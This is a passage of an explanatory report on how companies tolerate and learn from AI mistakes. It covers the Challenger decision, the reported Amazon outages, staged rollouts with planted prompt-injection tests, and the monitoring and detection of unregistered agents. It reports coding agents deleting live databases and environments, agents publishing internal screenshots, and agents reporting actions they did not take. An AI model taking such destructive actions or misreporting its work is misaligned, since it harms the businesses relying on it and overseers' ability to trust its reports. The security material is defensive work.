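Faster attackers weaken the case for tolerating any mistake that leaves a system open to attack, even one that would have been harmless a few years ago. They don't give a company much reason to delay adopting AI, because they will also find the gaps in its older systems and, if the trend continues, will be even faster by the time it adopts AI. Their speed doesn't matter for mistakes that do harm without an attacker, such as an agent deleting a database or an assistant showing an employee her manager's salary.

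### Which mistakes a company can afford

The table applies the three tests to common AI mistakes. The most tolerable are errors in drafts that someone checks, and deletions of data with a recent backup that the agent can't reach and the company has practised restoring. Limiting a tool's access makes every mistake in the table smaller, but it does little to make a leak easier to notice or undo.

| Mistake | Size | Visibility | Reversibility |
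|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot puts a wrong figure in a draft | Small, unless someone acts on it | Good only if someone checks | Easy before anyone relies on it |
| An assistant shows an employee a salary file | Depends on the file and how many people see it | Moderate, through logs or if she reports it | The company can correct the permission, but she can't unlearn the salaries |
| An employee pastes customer data into a personal chatbot account | As large as the material she can copy | Poor, especially on her own phone | Partial at best |
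| An agent publishes internal screenshots | Grows each time the agent repeats the method | Poor, because the work looks normal | The company can take down the originals but not other people's copies |
| An agent leaks a password or key | Everything the password or key opens | Poor until someone misuses it | Good if the company replaces it before anyone uses it |
| An agent deletes a live database, with a recent backup out of its reach | Up to the whole business, for hours or days | Immediate | Good, apart from the downtime and changes since the backup |
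| An agent deletes a live database and its backups | Up to the whole business, perhaps permanently | Immediate | Depends on whether the hosting company has a copy |
| An employee or agent leaves an internal tool open to the internet | Everything the tool can read | Poor without monitoring | The company can close the tool but can't recall copied data |
| An agent pays a criminal | Up to its payment limit | Often poor until someone checks the accounts | Possible for a short time, if the bank can stop the payment |

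## Whether organisations learn from mistakes or grow used to them

A company that tolerates early mistakes is counting on them to make later use safer, but it may get used to them instead. Suppose an agent deletes some files and the backup works. One manager takes away the agent's permission to delete, while another decides that the backups are good enough and changes nothing. The second manager isn't being reckless, and may feel safer than before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a whole organisation can come to accept a known danger because it has not yet hurt them. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

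### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas sometimes damaged these rings.

Schneier's 2016 essay *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* quotes a summary of how NASA engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. The design assumed that the rings would not be damaged at all. When some were, engineers found a solution and classed the remaining danger as an "acceptable risk". When damage appeared again, they attributed it to a different cause because they believed they had fixed the first problem. After enough shuttles had returned safely with damaged rings, flying with the flaw seemed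 normal.

Schneier describes a process in which "flagrant violations of procedure become normal" although everyone involved knows better. One of his readers objected that this is close to the opposite of Vaughan's view, and quoted her 2002 paper *Signals and Interpretive Work*. The reader seems to be right, because in Vaughan's account the engineers analysed each fault seriously and missed the danger because of how the evidence reached them. After the first damage and repair, five flights came back with nothing wrong with the boosters. Some later damage seemed to come from rare conditions, and some had been predicted by engineers, whose analysis showed that the joint could tolerate it. The shuttle was also a new design that came back with faults on every mission, so another one did not stand out. Each analysis became a precedent for the next, and the case for flying grew stronger as the damage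 accumulated. Vaughan thought that the same damage on a single mission might have shocked NASA into reconsidering.

The evening before the launch, the forecast was for far colder weather than at any earlier launch, and Thiokol's engineers advised waiting because rubber O-rings seal more slowly in the cold. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, which included damage after a warm launch, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The discussion had concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident also considered the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F (18°C) but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. NASA's undamaged flights had all taken place in warm weather, so they were poor evidence that a launch on a freezing morning would be safe.

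Deliberate rule-breaking matters too. Schneier lists seven causes of normalised deviance that John Banja identified in healthcare, and several would fit shadow AI, such as staff thinking the rules are stupid, believing they are breaking them for a patient's good, or being afraid to speak up. But a company can't detect the problem just by counting broken rules. *Rasmussen and practical drift* explains that written procedures are always incomplete, and that people doing dangerous work sometimes have to depart from them.

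### Clean records and attackers

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends an essay of the same name by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable, although a model won't always follow its instructions, especially when an attacker supplies some of the text. Because usually nothing goes wrong, he writes, companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". They then relax, and some drop human oversight altogether because "it worked last time".

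This mistake is easier to make with attacks than with ordinary faults. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant has a random fault that spoils one answer in 100. It then checks 300 answers and finds nothing wrong. A faulty assistant would get through 300 answers cleanly only about 5% of the time, so the chance that this one is faulty falls to:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%

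Now suppose the company wants to know whether a hidden instruction in an email could make the assistant leak data. It again starts at 50%. A vulnerable assistant would fall for the first attack, but there is only a one in ten chance that anybody attacks during the trial. A vulnerable assistant would therefore finish the trial with a clean record 90% of the time, and the chance that this one is vulnerable falls only to:

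(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

Although the same 300 answers are good evidence about the random fault, they are almost worthless as evidence about the attack. A longer trial may not help much, because attackers have little reason to target an assistant that 30 people use. They have more reason once it reads the finance department's mail, and by then the company is relying on the assistant's clean record. That record may also be wrong, because a successful theft can go unnoticed.

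Rehberger describes a tendency but doesn't measure how common it is. Some of the growing trust in AI models is also justified, because the best ones have become much harder to hijack since he wrote. The evidence for this comes from deliberate attacks on the models. A company can attack its own assistant in the same way. If the attacks fail, that is better evidence of security than ordinary use without incidents, at least for the kinds of attack its testers thought of.

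### Amazon's targets and the December interruption

Amazon offers a rare view of how a company responds to outages involving AI tools, although it disputes much of the reporting. In July 2025 it launched Kiro, a coding agent that it both uses and sells. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*, which cites the Financial Times. Managers tracked adoption closely.

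Such a target rewards AI use whether or not it is sensible. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon had told staff their AI use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching it anyway. Amazon also had a leaderboard that ranked employees by how much they used AI. Some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it, one of them after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging use. An engineer under this kind of pressure has a reason to give an agent a task she thinks is too risky for it.

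In mid-December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, failed for 13 hours in mainland China. GeekWire reported that four people had told the Financial Times that engineers let the AI agent Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said that this outage and another recent one were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

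Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer's role carried broader permissions than expected, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. The failure affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

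Amazon also added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

The two accounts of the December deletion are largely compatible, since the permissions made it possible and the agent chose to do it. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the damage whether a person or an agent gave the command, and narrowing them is the more dependable fix. But "user error" is an incomplete explanation because it leaves open whether an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted a live environment to solve the problem. That matters to a company that wants agents to do more of this work.

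### The outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week at the start of March. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a forum post quoting Business Insider, says this led to nearly 120,000 lost orders. The post also says that an internal review identified Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as one of the primary contributors. Three days later, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a "software code deployment".

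Amazon circulated a briefing note before a meeting about the outages on 10 March, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. In the note, the company listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. CNBC reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting, and Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw both versions. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

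Amazon rejected most of this the next day. It said that the outages were unrelated and that none involved AI-written code. Only one involved an AI tool, it said, and in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting a user error have a broader impact than it should have. It said that it had updated its guidance, but that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports an Amazon spokesperson's statement that these engineers did not need senior approval.

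Other safeguards were broader. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports temporary restrictions on about 335 critical retail systems, including ordering and payments. Engineers working on these systems had to get two reviews and document their changes before release, according to NDTV. This might explain part of the dispute over approvals, because a rule covering every change to a critical system would apply to AI-assisted changes without being specific to AI.

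If the original briefing note was right, Amazon had noticed a pattern lasting months and then removed the reference to it from a document meant to help engineers learn from the outages. That would be a clear example of the last of Banja's seven causes, leaders who withhold or dilute findings about problems. But if only one of the outages involved an AI tool, somebody may have deleted the reference because it was wrong. Outsiders can't settle this without the internal reviews, and The Stack found that AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year.

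Even Amazon's own account is only partly reassuring. In December, an AWS role with too many permissions let a single mistake wipe out an environment. In March, one engineer's mistake on the shopping site again spread further than it should have. AWS and the shopping site are separate businesses, so a new AWS rule would not necessarily have protected the site. Still, the site remained exposed to a kind of failure that AWS had already suffered.

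Some organisations also seem to be applying older checks less consistently. *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that in some of the failures, the requirement for two people to authorise changes was missing or bypassed. An Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that people come to rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one anonymous opinion, but human review also became less common at the software company that He and colleagues studied, with no rise in reversals. The company may have learned which changes can safely go unreviewed, or it may be growing used to a risk that has not yet caused problems.

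None of this shows that AI has made Amazon's outages more frequent. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, says that AI code should be judged against the human error rate. Amazon has not published the figures needed for that comparison.

### Blame and just culture

Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, worries more about Amazon's response to its outages than about the outages themselves (*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, 2026). He thinks AWS is normally excellent at taking responsibility for its failures. But when newspapers connected outages with AI, Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks, and both attributed the error to its engineers. Quinn thinks a healthy engineering culture would admit that the tool had contributed and say what was changing. A public rebuttal is weak evidence of how a company learns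 in private, and Amazon says it reviews incidents internally even when they don't affect customers. Still, engineers who expect to be blamed for an agent's actions have a good reason not to report the next incident.

Safety specialists in aviation and healthcare try to avoid this with a "just culture", in which the organisation protects people who honestly report mistakes but disciplines anyone who knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk. If an employee attaches the wrong file to a chatbot question and reports it, her manager thanks her and looks for a way to make the slip less likely. If she connects an agent to the live payment system after her manager refused permission, she faces discipline.

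The difficult cases lie in between. She might let a coding agent run unattended because everybody on her team does. Like Vaughan's engineers, she has stopped noticing the risk. Punishing her alone would mainly teach her colleagues to hide the habit. A manager can ask whether another competent person in her position would probably have done the same. If so, coaching the team and changing the agent's settings will do more good than a warning on her record.

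In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers would not normally be punished for incidents they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment can't explain the whole rise, and more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Even so, a company that introduces a just culture for AI should expect its count of known mistakes to rise at first, and a manager who treats that rise as failure will soon get fewer reports.

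### Telling tolerance from drift

A company that is learning from a mistake should be able to show a written explanation of the cause, a named owner, a changed control, a check that the change worked, and a limit on repeats. The table applies these five tests to a coding agent that published a screenshot and to Amazon's public statements about its outages.

| Test | After an agent publishes a screenshot | Amazon, December 2025 | Amazon, March 2026 |
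|---|---|---|---|
| Written cause | The agent could create a public repository without asking | A role with overly broad permissions | For the AI-related incident, advice from an outdated wiki, and systems that let the error spread |
| Named owner | One manager has to fix it by an agreed date | None named | None named |
| Changed control | The agent can no longer create public repositories | Peer review for access to live systems, and other safeguards | Updated guidance |
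| Check that it worked | Someone asks the agent to do it again, and the system refuses | None described | None described |
| Limit on repeats | A second case halts the rollout | None described | None described |

The gaps don't prove Amazon failed these tests, because a company can do all five in private. The reported two-review rule for critical systems would also be a much stronger control than updated guidance, which engineers can ignore.

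The recorded cause of a mistake has to be specific enough to show what to change. If the cause is recorded as "this role could delete a live environment", the company can remove the permission, but if it is recorded as "user error", the obvious response is to tell people to be careful. The limit on repeats works like an error budget, except that it counts mistakes with the same cause. A company needs to set this limit in advance, because each repeat can look like a special case after it happens, as O-ring damage did at NASA.

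By this standard, companies as a group are not learning very quickly. An agent deleted SaaStr's live database in July 2025. In the spring of 2026, Nolan reported that another had destroyed the live systems of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was updating a website. Grigorev wrote publicly that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. PocketOS lost its database the following month. All three recovered their data, but such recoveries can persuade people that the danger is acceptable. The share of breached organisations without a finished AI policy also rose between IBM's last two studies.

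Amazon has meanwhile changed some of its incentives. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November that the company's guidelines for software engineers now emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use, which removes one reason to use an agent for an unsuitable task. Monitoring was still a weak point in the summer, when *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a $1.8 million overspend on an AI coding project. Nobody had noticed the overspend for nearly five months, although a large bill should be easier to notice than most leaks.

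*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the Amazon team behind Kiro uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent has read-only access to the company's AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its actions only read information. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and supplies it to every later session. The agent also fixes the document that misled it, which is the right remedy when a wiki is out of date.

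The post promotes an Amazon product, but it also reports that the process for storing lessons has failed at least once. This matters because an agent can reuse a bad lesson as readily as a good one, and the agents that published screenshots did reuse a bad one. Engineers on the Kiro team review new instructions before the agent relies on them.

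## How to stage a rollout and monitor it

In a staged rollout, a company gives a tool more users, data or powers in steps, and each step depends on the results of the last. For example, the Amazon team behind Kiro lets the agent that investigates its alarms do little except read. The team could later let the agent restart a failed service, if its record and deliberate tests justified that.

People who hold any of the three positions on shadow AI can accept this arrangement. Most of the tool's functions stay blocked until someone has shown them to be safe enough. Staff get an approved tool with controls, as in a managed programme, and real use starts early, while there is little to lose. People with different positions will still disagree about how much evidence each step needs. Someone who favours blocking may want six months of testing before an assistant sends its first email, while an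 early adopter may want two weeks. But the company can settle this in advance, write down the answer and check it against results.

### What government agencies recommend

The most detailed official advice on staging is the joint guidance on agents from six cyber agencies, which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. They recommend deploying an agent in phases, giving it more access and independence in each, and reducing both if it fails.

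Their most important control is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Their examples of excessive access include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They want agents to receive temporary credentials for powerful actions when needed, and the system to check permissions at every request, because a permission that was reasonable at installation may not be a year later.

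A person should approve any action that would do a lot of damage or be hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If an agent asks to delete a log, the request waits until a person has reviewed it. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so operators can go back to one that worked.

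This is good advice, but it contains no numbers for how many users a phase should have, how long it should last or what failure rate should end it. A strict limit to non-sensitive tasks would rule out any assistant connected to a work mailbox, because nearly every mailbox contains something sensitive. A company that connects one anyway takes more risk than the agencies advise, which is a reason to be stricter about everything else.

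NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives more general advice in its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft organised under the headings of its existing Cybersecurity Framework. The profile is divided into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. Securing covers organisations that integrate an AI system into their environment, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, so a mail assistant belongs there. NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026, after the comment period.

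In December 2026, NIST (2026) also published a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. SI stands for "super intelligence", which NIST's recent documents appear to use for AI systems in general. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. For a mail assistant, they might mean naming the person responsible for it, listing what it can read and do, testing it, and acting on the results. A company can use NIST's functions to organise the work and the six agencies' list to choose controls, but it has to decide for itself when to move to the next stage.

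### A rollout for a mail assistant

Suppose a company with 20,000 office staff wants an assistant that reads employees' mail and eventually sends some. The company can expand who uses the assistant, which mail it reads and what it can do, but it should expand only one of these at a time. If 2,000 more people got the assistant on the day it began sending mail, and a message went to the wrong person, the company would struggle to tell which change caused it. Expanding two at once also multiplies the possible harm, since ten times as many users who can each lose ten times as much could together lose a hundred times as much.

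| Stage | Users | Mail it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | 10 testers | Invented mail in test accounts | Everything planned, inside a closed test system |
| Colleagues' mail | 200 staff from a mix of departments | Messages from colleagues | Search and summarise |
| More users | 2,000 staff | No change | No change |
| Outside mail | The first 200 | Adds messages from outside the company | No change |
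| Drafting | The first 200 | No change | Adds drafts, which the employee sends herself |
| Approved sending | The first 200 | No change | Adds sending, once the employee approves the message |
| Automatic sending | The first 200 | No change | Adds sending meeting times to colleagues without approval |

The company always gives new data and new powers to the first 200 people, while everyone else keeps what they already have. Once a stage has gone well, the company extends it to 2,000 people and then to all 20,000, under the same rules.

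Throughout the rollout, the assistant can't read the mailboxes of the legal, payroll and personnel teams, which need a separate review. It also can't open web addresses or load pictures from the internet, because attackers have used web addresses to carry stolen data out. Text from an outsider counts as outside mail even when a colleague forwards or quotes it.

The next table gives the tests for each stage. The numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would probably want stricter ones.

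| Stage | Entry test | Measures watched | Stop rule | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | The project has an owner, a supplier contract and working logs | Planted attacks that succeed, alerts that fail to go off | Any data leaves the test system | Delete the test accounts |
| Colleagues' mail | The last round of planted attacks failed, the stop control worked, and someone has corrected access to shared mailboxes | Mail shown to the wrong person, errors in 400 checked summaries | One such disclosure, or more than 8 serious errors | Disconnect the mailboxes and delete stored copies |
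| More users | Ten working days within the limits, with every reported fault fixed and retested | The same, separately for each department | The same | Return to the first 200 |
| Outside mail | 300 new planted attacks, none successful | Hidden instructions that the assistant follows, attempts to reach the internet | One successful attack, real or planted | Exclude outside mail again |
| Drafting | Twenty working days within the limits | Wrong facts and recipients in 400 checked drafts | One disclosure to the wrong person, or more than 8 serious errors | Remove the power to draft |
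| Approved sending | Staff catch at least 19 of every 20 errors planted in drafts | Wrong recipients, messages approved too quickly to have been read | One disclosure, or staff catch fewer planted errors | Cancel waiting messages and return to drafting |
| Automatic sending | Staff have corrected fewer than one in 200 proposed meeting replies | Replies per hour, complaints, recipients outside the company | One message to an outsider, or five wrong replies in a week | Cancel waiting messages and return to approval |

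The company tolerates no leaks but allows a small number of mistakes that it can correct. It checks a random sample of the AI's summaries and drafts because employees report only the errors they notice. When a stop rule applies, the company returns to the previous stage, finds the cause and repeats the entry test.

The planted errors test whether staff catch mistakes before approving drafts. An employee who has approved 50 good messages in a row may approve the next without reading it, even if it is addressed to the wrong person. The company should tell staff that some drafts contain deliberate errors, and block those drafts from being sent if someone approves them. If staff miss many of the errors, approval offers little protection, and the assistant isn't ready to send anything.

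When sending automatically, the assistant can only fill in a form with a time and a place, and ordinary software checks that the recipient is a colleague. An assistant that read private mail, took in strangers' text and wrote freely to outsiders would meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. With these limits, a hidden instruction might still cause a wrong meeting, but it would have very little room to leak a document.

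A company can't reliably recall an email after sending it, so the mail system holds every message from the assistant for ten minutes in case someone needs to cancel it, much as Railway now delays deletions. The company also needs a way to reverse updates. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, earlier test results may no longer apply, so the company repeats the planted attacks before it lets the assistant continue. Some suppliers don't let customers postpone an update or return to an older model, in which case the company can suspend the assistant's riskier powers until the tests are done.

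### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose the first 200 users each give the assistant 20 tasks a day for ten working days. If all 40,000 tasks finish without an incident, that sounds like strong evidence.

Let r be the chance of an incident in one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks in a row without an incident is:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which a clean record this long would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

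r ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 40,000 tasks, the bound is 7.5 incidents per 100,000. If all 20,000 staff then use the assistant at the same rate for 220 working days a year, they give it 88 million tasks. An incident rate at the bound would mean 6,600 incidents a year.

This doesn't predict 6,600 incidents, and the true number might be zero. It means that the pilot can't rule out a number that high.

A longer pilot lowers the bound only slowly. If 2,000 people use the assistant for 20 days, they complete 800,000 tasks, and if none causes an incident, the bound falls to 330 incidents a year. To rule out more than ten a year, the company would need 26.4 million tasks without an incident, or 66 working days of use by the entire staff, which is effectively a full rollout. For rare and serious incidents, a company therefore has to rely mostly on limiting the damage each one can do.

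The calculation also assumes that the company notices every incident. If it notices only 30% of them, a clean record on 40,000 tasks is no stronger evidence of safety than a clean record on 12,000 tasks would be if every incident were noticed, and the bound rises to 22,000 incidents a year.

Tasks aren't fully independent either, because one person's tasks resemble each other. If an employee's mailbox has the wrong permissions, many of her requests may go wrong while a colleague's never do. In the extreme case, where each person either has the fault or doesn't, the pilot contains only 200 independent observations. The upper bound is then 1.5% of people, or 300 of the 20,000.

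A pilot's incident rate doesn't reliably predict how many attacks will succeed after a wider rollout. Attackers have little reason to target a small pilot, and they repeat what works. If an email with a hidden instruction succeeds against one mailbox, the same email may succeed against thousands of others that use the same model. A company can therefore have no incidents during the pilot and thousands in one morning after the rollout expands.

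This is why the entry test for outside mail uses 300 planted attacks. If all of them fail, the same rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate, but only for attacks of that kind. The testers should therefore include people who keep changing their methods, and they can check their collection for gaps against the draft catalogue of attacks on agents that NIST (2026) published in November.

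### How quickly to add users

Once the assistant has passed a stage with 200 people, the company must decide how quickly to extend it to everyone else. Technology companies face the same decision whenever they change an app, and some have automated the decision.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system from Uber. In the paper's example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. At each step before the last, an equally large group goes without the feature for comparison. The system monitors measures such as the share of sessions in which the app crashes. If the feature makes one of them worse, the system alerts the developers, and either they or the system can turn the feature off.

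Checking results every hour would normally produce many false alarms, because small differences appear by chance and then vanish. Zhao and colleagues use a sequential test, which requires enough evidence to account for repeated checks. They found that it still raised too many false alarms when they treated every session as independent, because the same person can use the app many times. They corrected this by measuring how much results varied between groups of users.

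As Zhao and colleagues point out, a lack of alerts may only mean that too few people have the feature to reveal a fault. One of their methods therefore bases the next step on the harm that the data can't yet rule out. The company chooses a loss, C, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. If each user adds an estimated loss of m, with a standard deviation of s to show how uncertain the estimate is, the total number of users can rise to:

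N = C ÷ (m + z × s)

The value of z depends on the acceptable chance and is about 1.28 for 10%. Suppose the company will tolerate 100 extra wrong summaries, and early results suggest 0.01 extra wrong summaries per user, with an uncertainty of 0.02. The company can then give the assistant to about 2,800 people. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.005, it can give the assistant to about 6,100, even though the estimated error rate is the same.

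Zhao and colleagues tested this method on real data with an artificial fault added. It exceeded the chosen loss in 12% of trials, close to their 10% target, while the faster of two fixed schedules exceeded it in 22%. The slower schedule also exceeded it in 12% but took an average of 58 hours to detect the fault, compared with 44. They still recommend starting with a fixed schedule because it is easy to run and gives developers more control.

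Xu, Duan and Huang warn in *SQR* (2018) that a team which keeps testing and expands as soon as the risk looks low enough is more likely to expand something risky. A manager who checks the error rate every morning will eventually see a low one by chance. Unless the company uses a method that allows for repeated checks, it should set its decision dates in advance.

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, give the whole rollout one loss budget. The company also chooses δ, the acceptable chance of overspending it, and divides that chance among T stages. If every stage gets the same share, the chance for each is:

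1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

If the overall chance of exceeding the budget is limited to 5% across five stages, each stage gets about 1%. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left. It then chooses the largest group, up to half the users, that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within that stage's share. After a stage that uses a lot of the budget, the next group is smaller, and may be zero. The method works like an error budget that also sets the speed of the rollout. When a feature starts badly and improves, saving some of the budget for later can make the whole rollout faster, because more is left once the feature works.

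Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of rollout 5,000 times each. In four of them, the budget ran out about 1.2% of the time, well within the 5% limit. The method failed in the fifth, where the feature became more harmful at every stage, because the algorithm predicts each stage from earlier ones.

An AI rollout that adds powers could easily follow the same pattern, since a month of summaries shows little about what will happen when the assistant starts sending mail. A company should therefore use these methods only to add users, and set a new budget whenever it adds data or powers. The methods limit the chance of exceeding a given loss but don't cap the loss itself. They suit frequent, visible problems such as wrong summaries much better than rare leaks. Li and colleagues also assume that one user's results don't depend on who else has the feature. That assumption would have failed at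 the software vendor whose agents shared a method for publishing screenshots.

### Logs, alerts and privacy

A stop rule works only if someone notices when its conditions are met. For each task, the mail assistant's log should record who made the request, which messages the assistant opened, what it tried to do, and who or what allowed or refused the action. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise against letting agents write to their own logs. They also recommend comparing an agent's account of its work with independent system records, because an agent may report actions it didn't take.

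The agencies admit that these logs are long, repetitive and difficult to interpret, so a company needs alerts to flag the entries worth checking. The assistant in the example handles 400,000 tasks a day at full scale, so an alert that goes off for one harmless task in 1,000 would produce 400 false alarms a day. Even at the highest incident rate consistent with the 40,000-task pilot, there would be only 30 real incidents a day among those false alarms, and staff would soon stop checking the alerts.

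Alerts are more useful when they cover things that should never happen, such as the assistant writing to an outsider without approval or opening 5,000 messages in an hour. An alert for bulk reading might have helped WorkOS, where an intruder went unnoticed for five days. The agencies also suggest restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it does something unexpected, which limits the damage while someone investigates.

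Official standards for this work are unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibility between AI developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. A company buying an AI assistant should therefore settle in the contract which logs the supplier will keep and how quickly it will hand them over.

A log of what an assistant does with someone's mail also records that person's working day. Canale and Soulis warn of a milder version of this problem in their program for detecting agents on employees' computers. The program records the names of tools and never reads prompts or files, but its hourly records for each user still form a timeline of when that person works with an agent.

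In the European Union, an employer needs a legal basis for such monitoring, may collect only the data it needs, and must tell employees about it. Canale and Soulis think the usual basis would be the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems. They rule out consent because employees are rarely free to refuse. They also advise employers to assume they need to formally assess the effect on privacy. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before it introduces tools that can monitor staff.

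Deleting logs quickly protects privacy, but organisations in IBM's latest study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach. If the company deletes everything after 90 days, it may have no evidence left by the time it discovers a breach. One compromise is to keep the text of requests for a few weeks and a bare record of actions for a year. Security staff could open an employee's text only after an alert and with a second person's approval.

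### Finding agents that nobody registered

The company can monitor only the agents it knows about. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a register that gives each agent its own identity and permitted role. Staff regularly compare the register with the agents that are actually running, and the company's systems refuse access to unregistered agents. This protects systems that check identities, but an unregistered agent using an employee's login looks like the employee to them.

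*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the inventory from automatic activity records instead of relying on staff to declare what they use. The design scans records that programmers already send to monitoring services such as Datadog, and registers any AI system it finds. This should catch an undeclared AI feature in a company's own product, but it would miss an agent on an accountant's laptop that sends no records to those services.

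Canale and Soulis's detector looks for agents on the computers themselves. They tested it on one Windows laptop with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, and ran the full test five times. For comparison, they tried two rules based only on behaviour, which flag a program that has an encrypted connection to an outside service and also runs commands, as many agents do.

Both behaviour-only rules flagged four of the nine harmless programs. Three were copies of the artificial agents, except that they contacted an ordinary service instead of an AI one. The fourth was a routine installation of programming software. The rules also missed two or three of the 12 agents, including one that used a model on the laptop. On a real computer, one of the rules flagged the part of Windows that displays the desktop.

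Canale and Soulis's own detector also checks which service a program connects to. It flagged none of the harmless programs and found each of the 12 agents in most runs, though it found two of them in only three runs out of five. These results overstate the detector's accuracy, because Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same tests. The detector also missed an agent that used an unknown intermediary, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one).

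Agents that work intermittently are harder to find. Canale and Soulis ran one that contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection in between. They scanned for it 40 times at random intervals and detected it in 15 of those scans (38%). If each hourly scan has the same chance of success, an agent that works for eight hours has about a 98% chance of being detected that day, while one that works for an hour has a 38% chance.

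This assumes that the scans are independent, but scans at regular intervals may not be. In the main tests, the detector found the intermittent agent in three of five runs with ordinary access and in none of five with administrator access. The cause was timing, not the extra access. The scans and the agent both followed regular schedules, and in the failed runs the scans kept falling just after the connection had closed. Random scan times would avoid this.

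The detector is also more likely to miss agents that use certain other AI services. The intermittent agent used Anthropic's service, which has its own range of internet addresses. Other providers share addresses with unrelated websites, and the detector can recognise them only while Windows still has a record of the name the program looked up. In the tests, that record lasted no more than five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open all afternoon.

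The detector's scan takes about a sixth of a second, so a company loses little by running it. But a clean report is weak evidence that a computer has no agents. Canale and Soulis recommend first running the detector without showing notices to users, so that the company can count false alarms. Staff still need to know about the monitoring before that trial begins.

### Stopping an agent mid-task

A stop control has to work outside the model. If an employee types "stop" into the chat, the model receives another piece of text to interpret, and it may finish what it was doing first. An effective stop has several steps:

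1. Halt the program that carries out the agent's actions, along with any other agents or scheduled scripts it has started.
2. Cancel its access tokens, so that nothing left running can use them.
3. Cancel any emails or payments that are still waiting.
4. Save the logs.
5. Work out what the agent had already done, and reverse what can be reversed.

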